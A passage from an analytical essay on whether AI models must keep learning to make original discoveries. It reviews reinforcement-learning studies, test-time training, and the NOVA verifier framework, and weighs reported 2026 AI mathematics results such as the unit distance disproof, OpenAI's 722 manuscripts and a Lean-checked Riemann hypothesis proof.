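By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its starting model, no matter how many attempts each was allowed. This fits the puzzle experiment, but for an open problem there is no stronger model to learn from.

### ProRL

Mingjie Liu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in 2025 using prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for an unusually long time and took several steps to keep it exploring. They argued that training narrows a model's reach mainly in fields where the starting model already had a lot of practice, such as mathematics, and can extend it elsewhere.

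*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, tested it with far more attempts. The starting model and a later version of the ProRL model both got between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each of 3,404 questions. Both solved 2,388 of the questions at least once, and neither solved 793. The ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but it failed on 175 that the starting model did solve.

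Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits Liu and colleagues' explanation. One of the tasks was to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. On graphs with 20 points, an earlier ProRL model stayed ahead of the starting model even at the largest number of attempts. But there were also more losses outside mathematics, at 113. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the earlier ProRL model got 28% right on one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model reached 40% and the ProRL model 30%.

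After training, every model that Wu and colleagues tested lost the ability to solve more questions than it gained, but for the two largest, with 14 billion weights, both numbers were tiny. Out of nearly 3,000 questions, one of them solved 16 that it hadn't solved before and failed 23 that it had. Repeating the attempts could change some of those results, so the safest reading is that training hardly changed which questions the larger models could solve.

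### What pass@k leaves out

A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability. With unlimited attempts, it would eventually produce any proof that fits in its output, but so would a program that typed at random. Wu and colleagues therefore separate what a model could produce in principle from what it can produce in a realistic number of attempts. If training raises the chance of producing a proof from one in a billion to one in ten, a mathematician gains a proof she would never otherwise have seen, even though it was possible before training.

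This matters more for long arguments. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the model has a 1% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of completing the proof is 10⁻²⁰. If practice on easier problems raises the chance for each step to 50%, the chance of completing the proof becomes 1 in 1,024. So training can bring an unfamiliar result within practical reach even if it only makes familiar steps more reliable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar argument against Yue and colleagues, claiming that a curriculum (problems in a planned order, usually from easier to harder) can take a model beyond its starting ability.

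Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k, which could favour the starting model because its answers vary more, but guessing probably isn't the main explanation for its results. Many mathematics tests check only the final answer. In the competition above, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes on the hardest questions in a set of school mathematics problems. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 questions it answered correctly. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

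A more serious limitation is that these models are small by commercial standards, and most had fairly short training. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model beyond what it could do at the start. Their results are good evidence that training on its own attempts doesn't automatically widen what a model can do, but weak evidence that it can't.

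### Training on a single open problem

A discovery doesn't require a model to get better at problems in general. It would be enough if training helped with the one problem the system is working on. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, took gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and kept training it while it searched for a solution to a single problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, repeats these steps 50 times, at a cost of about $500 per problem:

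1. The software chooses eight starting points from a store of earlier solutions. It favours those that have led to high scores but leaves some room for neglected ones.
2. The model makes 64 attempts from each starting point, or 512 in all.
3. A program scores the attempts, and the software adds new solutions to the store.
4. Training shifts a small set of added weights towards the best attempts.

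Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, whereas a discovery needs only one excellent result. TTT-Discover therefore gives an attempt with score R the weight

w = exp(βR) / (average of exp(βR) over attempts from the same starting point).

Training makes attempts with w above 1 more likely and the others less likely, apart from a correction that keeps the model from drifting too far. If β is 2 and four attempts score 1, 1, 1 and 2, their weights are 0.39, 0.39, 0.39 and 2.84. A larger β would give the best attempt an even larger share of the weight.

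The researchers compared this with a frozen model on one task, which was to write a fast program for a calculation used in protein-structure prediction. Every version had the same number of attempts:

| System | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Frozen model, no reuse of stored solutions | 5,352 |
| Trained model, no reuse | 5,274 |
| Frozen model, with reuse | 2,061 |
| Trained model, with reuse | 1,203 |
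| Best human program | 1,371 |

Training alone barely improved the best time. The store alone improved it a great deal, and adding training cut it by another 42%. Only versions with both beat the human record. The kind of training also mattered, since rewarding the average score instead gave a best time of 1,986 microseconds, hardly better than the frozen model's.

This is the most direct test so far of the link between learning and originality, and it supports the objection. The frozen system had the same model, the same way of choosing stored solutions and the same number of attempts, but it stopped well short of the record. But this is one programming task, and the researchers report a single best time for each version, so luck may explain some of the gap. Training also takes computation that a frozen system could have used for more attempts.

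The advantage was smaller on a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1955, which involves splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups, A and B. Each number in B is subtracted from each number in A, and the aim is to make the most frequent difference occur as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, putting 1 and 2 in A makes one difference occur twice, while putting 1 and 4 in A makes each difference occur only once. Mathematicians want to know how low the count of the most frequent difference, divided by n, can be when n is very large.

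The best human upper bound was 0.380927. AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.380924, and TTT-Discover then lowered it to 0.380876. But the same model with frozen weights and no store reached 0.380906 after 25,600 independent attempts, which also beat AlphaEvolve's record. The frozen model thus made about two-fifths of the trained model's improvement on the human bound without learning anything. On a task of removing noise from biological data, a frozen model with an evolutionary search scored 0.70 on one dataset, and TTT-Discover scored 0.71.

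TTT-Discover also learns in a narrower sense than Patel has in mind. It trains a model to solve one problem, and the researchers treat the changed weights as a means to that end. They didn't test whether a model that had improved one program was any better at improving the next. So a system could benefit from changing its weights during one project and still start the next with no more skill than before.

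Like FunSearch, the method relies on a score that shows degrees of improvement. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say they can't yet apply it to problems where an answer either passes or fails.

Rewarding high scores so strongly can also make the search too narrow. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CURIO* that an approach with a low score now may still be worth refining, but that training can make the model try it too rarely to find out. They therefore add a bonus for surprise. When the model chooses an unlikely token, a second network tries to predict how the model's internal state will change, and the bonus is larger when the prediction error is larger than usual. Averaged over three runs, this improved on TTT-Discover's training in five of six mathematical tasks, by up to 18.3%. The resulting programs also varied more in structure. Feng and colleagues caution that a surprising step isn't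 necessarily a new or useful idea, but a program still scores every solution, so a mistake doesn't count as a success just because it is surprising.

### When early successes crowd out others

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse what would happen if a system kept learning from its discoveries indefinitely. In their mathematical framework, a model generates candidates, a verifier accepts some, the system stores those, and training on the store produces the next version of the model. They prove that the system will eventually find every valid result in a finite field if four conditions hold:

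1. It never loses a valid result that it has found.
2. Every result it hasn't found keeps a real chance of appearing.
3. The verifier's chance of accepting a valid result never falls below some fixed level.
4. The verifier never accepts a false result.

"Eventually" may mean longer than anyone can wait. The condition about undiscovered results is also easy to break. If a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each round, the system has a better than 99% chance of finding it within 5,000 rounds. But if that chance halves after every round, the system's chance of ever finding the proof is less than 2 in 1,000.

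Retraining can cause this kind of decline. Suppose a system is equally likely to try either of two proof methods at first, but happens to succeed with one of them. If each round of retraining doubles the odds of the successful method relative to the other, the system is 1,024 times as likely to try that method after ten rounds. It might never try the other method, even if that is the only way to prove an important theorem.

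Avestimehr and colleagues show that anchoring can prevent this. In each round, training also pulls the model back towards a fixed original distribution, such as the pretrained model's. Let η be the strength of the training on accepted results, λ the strength of the pull, and L the largest difference in training score between two results. If the system starts from the original distribution, the probability of any result never falls below exp(−ηL/λ) times its original value. When ηL/λ is 3, that floor is about 5% of the original probability. With enough attempts, the model will eventually produce even an unlikely result if its probability stays above a floor, but may never do so if the probability keeps shrinking.

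The framework offers a plausible explanation for the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found, but their experiments don't support the remedy. Adding a penalty for drifting away from the starting model made pass@128 much lower. ProRL also used such a penalty, but it reset the reference point from time to time. A formula for the probability of each result may not describe real training, which updates millions or billions of weights at once.

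Anchoring also can't supply a result that has no realistic chance under the original distribution unless something first widens the range of candidates. In the framework, a human expert can do this by suggesting a direction or contributing candidates, and so could a method that combines results the original model wouldn't have combined.

### When easy discoveries run out

A verifier that rarely makes mistakes can be good enough early in a search but useless later. Suppose a model generates 100,000 candidates, of which 1,000 are valid and new, 50,000 are false, and the rest repeat earlier discoveries. The verifier accepts 90% of the valid new candidates and 0.2% of the false ones. The store gains 900 discoveries and 100 errors, so 10% of the new material is wrong.

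After the system has found most of the easy results, another 100,000 candidates might contain only 10 that are valid and new. If 50,000 are still false, the same verifier now accepts 9 discoveries and 100 false candidates, so 92% of the new material is wrong. The verifier is as accurate as before, but there are fewer discoveries among the same number of false candidates.

In general, let M be the share of candidates that are valid and new, U the share that are false, and r the chance that the verifier accepts a valid one. To keep the share of errors in the new material at or below f, the verifier's rate of false acceptances can be at most about

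δ = rMf / (U(1 − f)).

For f = 10%, the verifier in the early search can accept at most 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.9), or 0.2%, of false candidates. In the later search, the limit is 0.002%, or one false candidate in 50,000. When valid discoveries become a hundred times rarer, the verifier has to become a hundred times stricter, unless the model also learns to produce fewer false candidates.

Similar arithmetic applies to Gwern's critic, but his loop keeps the model frozen, so an error stays in the database, where someone can delete it. When a system retrains on its store, the error also makes similar errors more likely in the next round, and the verifier may accept those for the same reason it accepted the first. Anchoring limits how far this can go but doesn't remove the error.

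A formal proof checker avoids the problem because it doesn't accept false proofs. This is a strong reason to expect self-training to go further in mathematics than in medicine, where a useless drug can appear to work in a trial by chance.

Even with a perfect verifier, later discoveries can take more attempts than earlier ones. For example, the frequency of a system's jth most common valid result might be proportional to 1/jᵅ, with α greater than 1. The number of attempts needed to find D different results then grows in proportion to Dᵅ. If α is 2, finding ten times as many results takes a hundred times as many attempts.

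But NOVA treats the set of possible discoveries as fixed and each discovery as a separate item. It leaves out how a new concept or instrument can make many other results easy to find, and Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture this kind of conceptual change. Its cost law is therefore more convincing for a search through a known space than for the whole history of a science.

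### When the model has to check itself

Many new ideas can't be verified quickly. A system could instead try to judge them against its own knowledge. *Autolearn* (Choi, 2026) tested how well this works, using 60 short passages about science. Twenty described things the model already knew, 20 described real discoveries made after its training data ended, and 20 described plausible falsehoods.

Choi first measured surprise, the average of −log P over a passage's tokens, where P is the probability the model gave each token. Familiar passages averaged 1.25 and the others about 2.2, so high surprise was a good sign that a passage was unfamiliar. But average surprise differed by only 0.12 standard deviations between the discoveries and the falsehoods. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, using surprise to pick the discovery from one true and one false passage would give the right answer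 about 53% of the time.

The model then wrote questions and answers about each unfamiliar passage, including whether the proposed mechanism could work, and checked the answers against its existing knowledge. Fourteen of the 20 discoveries (70%) passed every check, as did 13 of the 19 falsehoods that Choi could test (68%). In NOVA's terms, these are the rates at which the model accepted valid and false results, and even the early search above could tolerate accepting only 0.2% of false ones.

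Choi trained the model on material from both kinds of passage, with slightly stronger updates for answers that had survived more checks. A single pass of this training didn't lower the model's accuracy on direct questions about the false passages, so a few errors don't immediately ruin a model. But Choi did not test repeated rounds of training on claims the model itself had invented, which is where NOVA predicts errors will build up.

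A stronger model might catch more of the falsehoods. But checking whether ideas agree with existing knowledge also counts against true ideas that overturn part of it, as Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit did.

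## What the discoveries of 2026 show

Gwern asked in 2025 why no language model had made a major breakthrough, which was a fair question then but is now outdated. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how an OpenAI manager announced that October that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The model had only found existing solutions in the literature. The problems looked open because Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who lists them on a website, didn't know of those solutions.

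In 2026, models produced results that leading mathematicians accept as new and important. The objection could still be partly right if knowledge accumulated during the work, whether in the weights, the context, files or the people who worked with the model.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős studied how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A straight row with unit spacing gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős found that rescaling the grid gives more, roughly n to the power 1 + C/log log n, where C is a constant. This exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep it a fixed amount above 1.

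OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014, which means that each doubling of the points raises the number of pairs per point by about 1%. The best upper bound, from 1984, is much higher, with an exponent of 4/3.

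Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries create more pairs at distance 1. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports Sawin's explanation that the obvious version of this idea, taking bigger and bigger pieces of one number system, only leads back to Erdős's bound. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer number system at every step.

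Nine mathematicians from outside OpenAI checked the proof, and *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter and somewhat more general version. So the result is new and correct. Alon says every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem, which is good evidence that the result is valuable.

The proof used tools that number theorists had known for decades, so it didn't need a new concept. According to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026), the model pioneered no genuinely new techniques. But Arul Shankar, one of the nine, thinks the proof shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Both can be right, since the originality was in applying the tools to a problem where nobody expected them to help.

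According to Bloom, a human solver would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to prove Erdős wrong, think of moving his grid into other number systems, and know the specialised subject of class field theory. Bloom thinks the model managed all four through exceptional patience and very broad knowledge. Pretraining can supply the knowledge, and a long computation can supply the patience, so neither requires a model to keep learning from one month to the next.

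OpenAI says the model was general-purpose and had no added software for searching through proof strategies. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's reasoning, which suggests that whatever the model learned about the problem while working on it was in its context. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how long the successful attempt took.

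After that, people did much of the learning. They simplified the proof, found a value for δ and began applying the result elsewhere. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026) cited the nine mathematicians' paper before the end of May.

### One prompt, or one football match

Some of the year's results came from models that anyone could use. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that an amateur named Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro a single prompt about another Erdős problem. The solution seems to use a method that nobody had tried on problems of that kind, though the magazine says it is too soon to be certain. The model could have accumulated very little from experience with the problem, because it received only one prompt and nobody had prepared it beforehand.

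In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic disproved the Jacobian conjecture with Claude Fable 5, after a colleague, Akhil Mathew, suggested the problem. The conjecture says that if a set of polynomials meets a certain condition, other polynomials can undo it. A single set that meets the condition but can't be undone is enough to refute it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, several independent mathematicians have verified the disproof.

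Meta's model Muse Spark contributed to six papers that solve five open problems. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the mathematicians used an ordinary chat window. They were co-authors, so they could carry ideas from one conversation to the next.

In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An early version of its model Astra found the solutions, and people then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at the prices it charges for its Sol model, or $200 each.

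But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said there had been no progress toward the main results for at least a decade. Other mathematicians had therefore accumulated some of the knowledge behind those two results, and the model may have got it from its training or from a search.

### The 722 manuscripts

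OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an "internal frontier model". The company posted the manuscripts in a public repository with rules for revising and citing them.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the manuscripts are the results OpenAI considered significant enough to publish. The model may also have solved problems that OpenAI left out, so the 9% obtained by dividing 372 by 4,000 isn't a success rate.

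An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, though the elapsed time may have been different. OpenAI says most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). If that is accurate, most of these agents weren't working from a shared notebook that grew over several weeks.

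The weights, however, were probably changing during at least part of the period in which this model was solving open problems. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says the company began training the model on 28 August. By 21 September, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says this took less than a month of training.

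The three-hour average is compatible with two explanations. Perhaps one finished version of the model solved each problem from scratch, in which case the hundredth solution didn't depend on the first 99. Or perhaps OpenAI trained the model on its early successes, and later versions were better at mathematics as a result. In that case knowledge accumulated in the weights, even though each attempt was short. OpenAI hasn't named the model or published its prompts, and it is unclear whether it trained the model on any of the solved problems.

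### How good are the manuscripts?

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the 372 solved problems came with Lean code, which lets a computer check the proof. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the problems. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

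OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) says the error ruined an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. The company also revised 14 more, correcting some proofs and clarifying the assumptions in others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's later article says outside experts detected the sign error.

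A false result entered the store and led to two more. This is a small example of the danger the NOVA framework describes, in which a system builds on its own mistakes. The 17 withdrawals and revisions are only about 2% of the manuscripts, but nobody can have checked all 722 carefully in a day.

Mathematicians disagree about the quality of the results. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area and found seven relevant. Only one of the 30 had a Lean check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the day of the release began a new era for mathematics.

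The repository includes some very large claims, among them a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. It will take years to determine which are correct. For now, the release is good evidence that short attempts can produce many correct new results, but weaker evidence about how many are important.

### A theorem that outsiders noticed

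On 24 November OpenAI added a paper about how quickly a computer can multiply matrices. The standard measure is an exponent, which is 3 for the ordinary method, so doubling the size of the matrices takes 2³ = 8 times as many steps. With Strassen's method it takes 7 times as many. The paper claims that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, which means about 4.8 times as many.

Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) relays a New Scientist report of 4 December that two outsiders, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT, had noticed something in the paper that might be more important. The argument gives a new lower limit on the number of logic gates (the basic components of a computer chip) that any circuit needs for a much simpler task, checking whether all the items in a list are different.

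Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* gives the limit for a list of size n as n(log n)ᵃ gates, where a is some positive constant. If n is a million and logarithms are in base 2, log n is about 20. The limit is then about 20 million gates if a is 1, but 1.35 million if a is 0.1. The limit matters to theorists because it grows faster than n. Previous limits for comparable problems and circuits of this general kind had grown only in proportion to n. Williams says the subject had been a black hole for research since the early 1970s.

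Proving limits of this kind is one possible way to settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Zamir guessed that the chance of someone eventually settling it had risen from about 1% to perhaps 5%. This approach would require proving a limit that grows far faster than n(log n)ᵃ.

Lean checks cover the matrix multiplication part. Zamir says the rest takes little additional mathematics and is sure it is right, but other mathematicians haven't formally reviewed it. A separate preprint about the limit appeared on 4 December and also awaits review.

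If the result holds up, it could be the best example so far of a new concept from a language model. Williams called the approach a completely new framework for thinking about the limits of computation, although he couldn't yet explain precisely how it works. It is unclear how long the model worked or whether it used earlier results or further training.

The model mentioned the simpler problem in the paper's summary, but OpenAI had asked it about matrices, and neither the model nor the company announced a breakthrough on circuits. Only people who had followed the subject for years saw why the result mattered. This doesn't prove the model couldn't have done so, since perhaps nobody asked it.

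### Work that took days

Some of the year's results took longer than a few hours. In August Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on one line. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of these zeros are on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Two Anthropic mathematicians checked the argument, and Claude produced a version that a computer could verify.

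Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 other copies of itself to examine its approaches. The staff did little more than encourage it. To benefit from 650 failures, the system needed some record of them, so it probably accumulated knowledge, but within a single project.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the solution took about 88 hours, plus 17 hours to formalise and check the proof. OpenAI had started training the model 11 days before the announcement.

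Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the proof is technically correct but have learned little from its 166 dense pages. A Cambridge team found that the Lean code used to check the proof doesn't match the written argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The team's leader thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

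People had been getting close to a solution for years. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who were working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. Either way, the model started from a large published literature. If the allegation is true, part of the progress also came directly from Alpöge and Buckmaster's unfinished work.

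The dependence on earlier research is clearest in OpenAI's result on Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. On 26 October the company said a model had proved that the theory is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted the result on 10 November, after checking that about a million lines of Lean code stated the right problem. They don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

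The model built on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s, adding decades' worth of work to his approach. The physicist Edward Witten thinks that ten people like Balaban would have finished the first half of the problem by the 1990s. The second half, known as the mass gap, has no such programme to build on, and Witten guesses that a solution is still far off.

### The Riemann hypothesis

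The longest project was Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which he announced in a four-page note on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that a timeline compiled by Claude runs from 6 October to 16 November, almost six weeks.

A standard formula predicts how many primes there are up to any number. Up to a trillion, it predicts about 37.6 billion and is wrong by 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, the error stays small even for numbers far too large to check. Many theorems also depend on the hypothesis or on a more general version of it, which Alpöge says the same method proves.

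He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method counts the solutions of an equation by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. To confirm that a zero is repeated, you take derivatives, but whole numbers have no suitable derivative.

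In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says they got round this by using a chain of transformations called theta lifts. He found a substitute for the derivative in the chain, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives the length as the square root of X, where X is the size of the sum over primes that they were trying to control. A sum up to a trillion therefore takes about a million lifts. Alpöge expects this step to astonish mathematicians.

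He says he steered the work towards the right setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. His description of them relies on a machine-written summary and, he warns, might make no sense. He also has a stake in how Claude's work is seen, since he works for Anthropic, whose shares had started trading the day before. These problems make the division of credit uncertain, but they don't cast doubt on the proof.

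### How the proof was checked

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines of it. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but someone still has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof are correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.)

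They gave four reasons:

1. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it before this proof existed.
2. Dozens of people ran the code, and it compiled without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers accepted the proof. Two of these come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

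This is a much stronger check than a quick reading by a few experts, and it removes most of the doubt about the first reports. But it gives very little insight into why the theorem is true. Alpöge had a draft of more than 250,000 pages, which he decided not to publish because it would be unreadable. He plans to understand the argument and write it up properly, and the Lean and Mathlib communities expect other mathematicians to help explain its new ideas.

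It is still hard to say whether the proof contains a new concept. Theta lifts were already known, but the proof uses a chain of a million of them to serve the same purpose as a repeated zero. This may turn out to be an ingenious use of a known tool or the beginning of a new theory.

### What carried six weeks of progress?

The whole project couldn't have fit in one of Claude's contexts. Even a context with room for 25 novels holds about 7,500 pages, and the draft was more than 30 times as long. So something outside the context had to preserve the progress from October to November.

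Some of the knowledge accumulated in Alpöge's own memory. He had been planning to work on this problem since he was a student, and he knew which earlier proof to imitate. Like Patel's editors, he could also notice that an approach was failing and remember this the next week. But he can't have remembered the details of the parts he doesn't yet understand.

Those details were probably stored in files. A Lean library is unusually good for storing them, because a later proof can use an earlier theorem by name. Claude would need to read only the theorem's short statement, not its long proof. Lean's checker would also stop a false step from spreading to later results the way OpenAI's sign error spread.

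However, it isn't clear when Claude wrote the library. According to Mint (2026), Alpöge dates the discovery to late on 15 November, five days before he released the code. If Claude formalised the argument only after that, the library couldn't have served as memory for the discovery, and Alpöge and Claude would have relied instead on ordinary notes, saved conversations or some other record.

The weights may have changed too. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement doesn't specify which Claude model Alpöge used. As a member of staff, Alpöge may have had access to unreleased models, and a better one could have become available partway through. There is no report that Anthropic trained Claude on the project while it was under way, but the published accounts don't rule this out.

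It is also unknown whether the August attempt helped. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, saw no way for the approaches in that run to prove the full hypothesis, and Alpöge's description suggests that the final proof used a different approach.

Over six weeks, a mathematician and a model, using whatever records they kept, accumulated enough knowledge to prove one of the most famous theorems in mathematics. We can't tell how much of that the model could have done without him. One test would be to give the files from early November to a fresh copy of the same Claude and let it continue alone. If it finished the proof, the files held what it needed. If it got stuck, the project probably relied on Alpöge's memory more than his account suggests.

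### Weaker cases outside proof

Results outside mathematics are less impressive so far. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

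These questions weren't in the published literature, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. They also had no proof checker to show when a promising idea had failed. But two questions are a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may be hard to satisfy with a different approach.

Anthropic announced in September that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A group in Copenhagen disputes the credit. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, the group says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the group accumulated the knowledge through four years of laboratory work, and Claude received the results as text.

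This case fits Silver and Sutton's view better than the proofs do, because somebody had to observe the enzymes before anyone could reason about them. Claude may still have contributed an important step, but to judge that we would need to know what the group had already worked out.

### The best reply to these results

A defender of the objection can say that mathematics is the easiest field for a model to be original in because its answers are right or wrong, as Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out. Biologists and historians have no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically.

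That is a good reason not to expect 372 discoveries in biology next month. But Gwern suggested that a frozen model can't produce any major novelty, and he didn't make an exception for mathematics. A checker that rejects bad proofs of the unit distance result couldn't supply the idea of using other number systems.

Another reply is that people chose the problems, as they did for AlphaEvolve. OpenAI supplied the 4,000 questions, Mathew suggested the Jacobian conjecture, and Alpöge had wanted for years to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has clearly shown a model choosing important questions for itself.

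The evidence on this point is starting to change, though. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in the October release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect the model posed those questions itself. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's question about this. Nobody had asked for the limit on circuits either, although people had to recognise its importance.

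The strongest reply is that these models had already learned from experience through reinforcement learning, so their discoveries don't show that imitating human text is enough. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers says AI systems went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher this year. This happened because developers trained new models and the knowledge accumulated in their weights, not because a single copy spent the year working on problems.

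This supports Silver and Sutton much more than Gwern. It suggests that a model needs to have learned a great deal, perhaps partly from its own attempts, before it can make a discovery. It doesn't suggest that the model has to keep learning for months while it works on the problem, and Price's single prompt would be hard to explain if that were necessary. OpenAI's October results would be much better evidence either way if the company said whether one fixed version of the model produced all of them, and whether it used any solved problem to train the model further.
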